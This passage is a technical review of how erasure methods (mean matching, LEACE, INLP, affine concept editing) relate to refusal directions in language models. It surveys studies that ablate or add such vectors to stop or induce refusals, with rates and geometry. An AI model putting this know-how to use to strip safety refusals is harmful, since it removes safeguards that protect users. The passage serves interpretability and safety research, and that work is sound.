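Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, use erasure theory to give another justification for steering along δ. They point out that erasing toxicity might be the wrong way to make a model less toxic, because a model that can't distinguish toxic text from other text might even produce more of it. They therefore look for an edit that changes only the unwanted class and gives it the same mean as the wanted class. Equal means satisfy the condition for linear guardedness, but this edit also determines where the activations end up.

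Suppose the edit applies x′ = Wx + b to the source class, which has mean μₛ, and must move that mean to the target μₜ. The mean squared change within the source class is then

E‖(W − I)(x − μₛ)‖² + ‖μₜ − μₛ‖²

The requirement fixes the second term, and the first is zero when W = I. So the smallest edit adds the difference in means to every source activation and leaves the target class unchanged. If harmless prompts are the source and harmful prompts are the target, that difference is δ. In their refusal experiment, Arditi and colleagues added δ to the activations of harmless prompts, which is the same edit at the layer and token position where they measured δ.

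In the worked example, the amount of change from the edit is 2, as the last row of the table shows. This is more than the change from LEACE, because only one class can move. EleutherAI's label-aware eraser moves both classes to the overall mean, and its amount of change is 1.

Unlike LEACE, this edit requires the class of each input. Singh and colleagues estimated the class with a small neural network in their gender classification experiments and, when generating text, by checking which class mean was nearer. Classification errors weaken the edit. If it shifts a fraction t of the source class and mistakenly shifts a fraction f of the target class, the remaining difference between the class means is (1 − t + f) times the original. Their gender network was 96.8% accurate, so with equal error rates in both classes, about 6% of the difference would remain. If the edit shifts every input, t and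 f are both 1 and the whole difference remains.

Mean matching and LEACE had similar effects on predicting professions from biographies. With GPT-2 activations, the gender gap in recognising people's true professions fell from 0.168 to 0.094 with mean matching and to 0.093 with LEACE. With BERT and Llama-2 7B, both methods made only a small difference. The similarity is unsurprising because both methods make the overall class means equal and leave other differences between the classes in place.

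Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second edit that also matches the covariances of the two classes. W must now reshape the source class, so the edit is no longer a pure shift. For normally distributed classes, it turns one distribution into the other while moving the representations the smallest average squared distance. It reduced the gender gap further with all three models, to 0.070 with GPT-2, but lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

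The second edit also worked better on text generation. Singh and colleagues took non-toxic prompts, sampled 25 continuations of each from GPT-2 Large, and recorded how often a continuation was toxic.

| Edit | Probability of toxic text | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| Matching means | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.09 | 30.7 |

A shift along δ removed about a third of the toxicity, and matching covariances removed almost two thirds, with some loss of fluency. The best competing method reached 0.02 but required extra training. Singh and colleagues suggest that their edits fell short partly because they fitted them to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation.

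## What erasure theory predicts about refusal edits, and how the predictions have fared

Erasure theory describes what a classifier can predict from edited activations, whereas refusal is a behaviour of the whole model. Applying the theory to refusal therefore requires assuming that later layers detect requests that should be refused roughly as a linear classifier would. Under that assumption, the theory makes several predictions about refusal edits. Researchers have since run experiments relevant to these predictions, though few set out to test the theory.

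### One direction per two-class label

The difference between two class means is always a single vector, however the model represents refusal. So the "single direction" of refusal partly reflects the choice to sort prompts into two classes. The empirical discovery was how much removing this vector changes behaviour. With k classes, the means can differ along up to k − 1 directions, so finer labels should yield more directions.

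Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests and of requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. For each kind, they subtracted the mean activation of benign prompts from the mean activation of prompts the model should decline. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of the resulting vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal.

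These cosines show that the directions differ, but they are weak evidence that the directions share a refusal component. Most of the vectors start from the same benign mean. If that mean and two category means were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two categories' directions would be 0.5 even if the categories were unrelated.

Ablation gives better evidence of a common component. Joad and colleagues computed one more vector from a mixture of all 11 kinds. Ablating it removed between 69.5% and 87.1% of the refusals in a common test set, depending on the model. Ablating the vector for a single kind removed at most 14.1% on Gemma and 39.1% on Llama 3 8B, and between 0.9% and 73.5% on Qwen 7B.

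Geometry may explain part of the mixture's advantage. If all 11 vectors had the same length and pairwise cosines of 0.5, their average would have a cosine of √(6/11), or about 0.74, with each of them. Ablating the average would remove 55% of the squared length of each category's difference from the benign mean, while ablating another category's vector would remove only 25%. After ablating the average, about two thirds of each difference's length would remain, enough for a linear classifier to detect. An edit can apparently stop most refusals without erasing the categories that prompt them.

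The results for single vectors are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues report that ablating their general safety vector made safety refusals collapse and left refusal rates of 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety requests. Yet the same vector removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the common test set. The contrast between single vectors and the mixture is probably more reliable than any one of these figures.

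When added at the highest strength, each of the 11 vectors made Gemma refuse at least 92% of all prompts, harmful or benign. Such a high rate would hide most differences between vectors, but the trade-off was also similar at lower strengths. The vectors differed more in the wording of the refusals. Vectors from requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals about not being human, while safety vectors led to refusals about harm or the law.

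The same two labels can also yield more directions. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* uses a clustering algorithm to find several typical points among the harmful activations and subtracts the harmless mean from each.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from behaviour instead of class means. They used gradient descent to find a vector whose ablation stops refusals of harmful prompts without changing answers to harmless ones, and whose addition causes refusals of harmless prompts. They then searched for several orthogonal vectors whose non-negative combinations, which form a cone, all work in this way. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the sampled directions were weak in the larger cones.

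They also found a refusal direction orthogonal to δ. This does not contradict the theorem about class means. If r has length one and is orthogonal to δ, then

(I − rrᵀ)δ = δ

so ablating r leaves the difference in means at that layer intact. A linear classifier can still predict the label there, but the model's behaviour changes. Wollschläger and colleagues found a partial explanation further on in the network: ablating r also weakened the activations' alignment with δ in later layers, and ablating δ weakened their alignment with r.

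### Removing more directions

Once an edit has removed δ at a layer, the class means there are equal. Removing more directions from that layer should damage other information without making the label harder for a linear classifier to predict.

INLP can test this prediction because it removes many directions. *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compared it with difference-in-means edits on five open chat models. Full INLP projection consistently suppressed refusal less than directional ablation did. Using only the leading INLP directions preserved most of the effect on refusal and kept perplexity close to its original level. This fits the prediction, since removing the later directions seems to have mostly damaged the model.

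The prediction does not explain why full INLP projection had *less* effect than ablation. If INLP removed δ completely, and both edits measured components from the origin and were applied at the same layers and tokens, both would leave every activation with a component of exactly zero along δ. The gap must therefore come from a difference in one of these conditions or from the other directions that INLP removes. The choice of layers is an obvious candidate. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer, so no later layer can restore the component, but later layers could restore it if the projection were applied at only some layers.

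Rocchetti and Ferrara also tried an INLP edit that reflects activations instead of projecting them. Reflection suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did. Projection left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while reflection moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite, and call for more work on this.

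A simple threshold could produce the same pattern. The prompts are either harmful or harmless, so the midpoint between the clusters does not represent any natural kind of prompt, let alone one without harmfulness. If the model starts to refuse somewhere between the harmless mean and the midpoint, projection leaves many activations on the refusing side, and reflection moves them past the threshold. One could test the two explanations by moving activations gradually from the harmless mean to the harmful mean. Refusal should rise steadily if there is a threshold, but something else should happen in the middle if the model has a distinct code for absence.

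Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence against the prediction. They searched for refusal directions that are independent in a stricter sense than orthogonality, meaning that ablating one does not change how strongly activations align with another at any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily increased the effect on refusal, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating δ. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain, so extra directions helped only when the search had optimised them for behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target answers for all the optimised directions may limit how distinct the underlying mechanisms are.

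*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues more generally that ablating a single direction cannot establish whether a model needs a piece of information. Its experiments use small synthetic tasks and compare removing successive INLP directions with removing the same number of random ones.

### Where the edit measures from

The choice of reference point doesn't affect a retrained linear classifier, but it should affect a language model's later layers because they keep their old weights.

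Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that ablation treats the origin as the point where a behaviour is absent. Typical activations can be far from the origin, and the usual level of most behaviours is not zero. Their alternative, affine concept editing, measures from the harmless mean μ₀ and then adds a chosen multiple of δ:

x′ = x − r rᵀx + r rᵀμ₀ + αδ

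Here r is δ scaled to length one. With α = 0 both class means move to the harmless mean, and with α = 1 both move to the harmful mean. Marshall and colleagues wanted α alone to determine whether a model refuses, whatever the prompt. Across ten models, their edit came closer to this than adding a multiple of δ did.

The reference point had its clearest effect in a version of RWKV, a recurrent language model that carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. Directional ablation made the model produce nonsense, while affine concept editing with α = 0 gave coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger edit in this model than in Llama 2.

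We would expect this from the common formula if RWKV's activations have a large average component along δ. Ablation would then move every activation far, as in the worked example, where the origin accounted for nearly all of the change. In a model whose harmless activations have almost no component along δ, ablation already puts harmful activations close to the harmless mean, so the correction changes little. But the evidence for incoherence is thin, because it comes from one recurrent model and the paper illustrates it with one prompt. Marshall and colleagues also apply their edit at a single layer, so a strict test of the reference point would have to restrict ablation to that layer too.

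The added harmless term is useful because it keeps activations in a region the later layers can handle. *COSMIC* (2025), which presents a method for choosing refusal directions, describes the term as preserving harmless information, but the term is the same for every prompt, so it cannot carry information about any particular one.

An experiment with affine concept editing also comes close to the gradual test of the threshold explanation. On Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts nearly matched each other at α = −0.5 and again at α = 1.5, so full control required going somewhat beyond both class means. INLP projection leaves activations near the midpoint, which corresponds to α = 0.5. If moving activations to the harmless mean doesn't stop all refusals, a projection that stops near the midpoint should suppress fewer of them. This is only suggestive, because the two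 experiments may have used different models and layers.

### Whether LEACE's smaller edit does less harm

LEACE changes the activations less than any other affine edit that erases a label, so one might expect it to have the fewest side effects. Marshall and colleagues tried it for refusal in preliminary experiments. They report in one sentence, without figures, that LEACE and similar methods did not give more consistent control and in many cases made control worse.

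One possible reason is that activations still vary along δ after LEACE, while ablation gives them all the same component in that direction. LEACE erases the label by making only the class averages equal, and it keeps the variation that other coordinates can predict. In the worked example, the first coordinate has a variance of 0.5 after LEACE and zero after ablation. If later layers compare the component along δ with a threshold, some prompts will still fall on each side after LEACE. Keeping this variation preserves information but works against the goal of affine concept editing, which was to make every prompt produce the same behaviour.

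LEACE also needs far more data. Suppose someone fits it to fewer prompts than an activation has dimensions (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). A linear classifier can then almost always fit the training labels perfectly, and on those prompts the LEACE formula reduces to

x′ = x + (p − Z)δ

EleutherAI's label-aware eraser makes the training means equal, but for a new prompt, how much of δ it subtracts depends on an overfitted classifier. The problem could be worse at tokens unlike those in the training data, because an oblique projection can lengthen activations.

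There may also have been little to gain. *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace* reports that difference-in-means and probe directions for refusal are highly, though not perfectly, aligned. LEACE's readout vector points along the least-squares weights, so if those weights are also closely aligned with δ, LEACE is close to an orthogonal projection about the overall mean.

LEACE matched or outperformed the alternatives in other direct comparisons, but those tested concepts other than refusal. In the toxicity test by Gaintseva and colleagues, LEACE protected unrelated content better only at high strength, and in concept scrubbing it did less damage than an orthogonal method. Neither result establishes whether LEACE is better for refusal, where the datasets are usually small and the goal is a particular behaviour.

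A small change in activations also doesn't guarantee a small change in answers. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes in the model's outputs on harmless prompts while searching for a direction to ablate. Averaged over seven models, ablating this optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 points for ablating δ. Both edits are orthogonal projections through the origin, so the difference comes from the choice of direction.

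### What linear erasure leaves open

Linear guardedness applies only to one label, at the layer and token position used to fit the eraser. It therefore doesn't guarantee that erasing refusal also erases harmfulness, which is a related but distinct label. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that language models represent the two separately. According to Joad and colleagues, that work shows that harm-related directions may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's request, before the position where researchers usually measure refusal. In an online discussion, Zhao suggested that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by directly eliciting the words of a refusal. If so, a model could stop refusing after ablation and still represent the request as harmful.

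*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* finds a similar separation in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that reasons in text before answering. One vector tracks harmfulness before the model reasons, another tracks whether the prompt and the reasoning fit together, and a third tracks refusal. The refusal vector separated its classes best, but its causal effect was brittle. Amnesic probing experiments on BERT had already shown that probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a property.

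Erasing a label overall can also leave it readable within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, whose theorem on this conflict the LEACE section described, applied LEACE to chest X-ray embeddings to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. A classifier attacking the edited embeddings did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so an overall check would have found no problem. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings still revealed chest-tube status. The paper therefore proposes a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis.

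For refusal, the corresponding subgroups would be topics or kinds of request. Ablating the overall δ makes the harmful and harmless means equal, but the two means can still differ within requests about one topic, such as fraud or medical advice. In a related case, Joad and colleagues found that non-safety refusals survived ablation of the safety vector, although they had fitted that vector to only one kind of refusal.

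Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear information about a concept, as the earlier INLP experiments showed. Avitan and colleagues tested their nonlinear method, MANCE, in 119 settings, 39 of them with language models. Applying it after INLP or LEACE consistently reduced what remained of the erased concept. At each step, MANCE moves an activation only along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, on the hypothesis that moving it outside the region of natural activations damages other concepts. RWKV's incoherence after ablation would fit that hypothesis. But Avitan and colleagues evaluated their edits with probes, so their results don't show whether a chat model's later layers use the remaining nonlinear information to refuse.

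The theory also gives no guarantee for fitting a vector at one layer and removing it at all the others, as directional ablation does, though this works well in practice. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* tested Llama-3.1 8B by ablating each layer's own difference-in-means vector. Skipping the layer that had supplied the original refusal direction did not change the result, so that layer was not necessary, but its vector still worked when applied at every layer. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi found that ablating at a few middle layers was roughly as effective as ablating at all layers. One vector can plausibly work at many layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of a difference between class means at one layer should carry over to the next.
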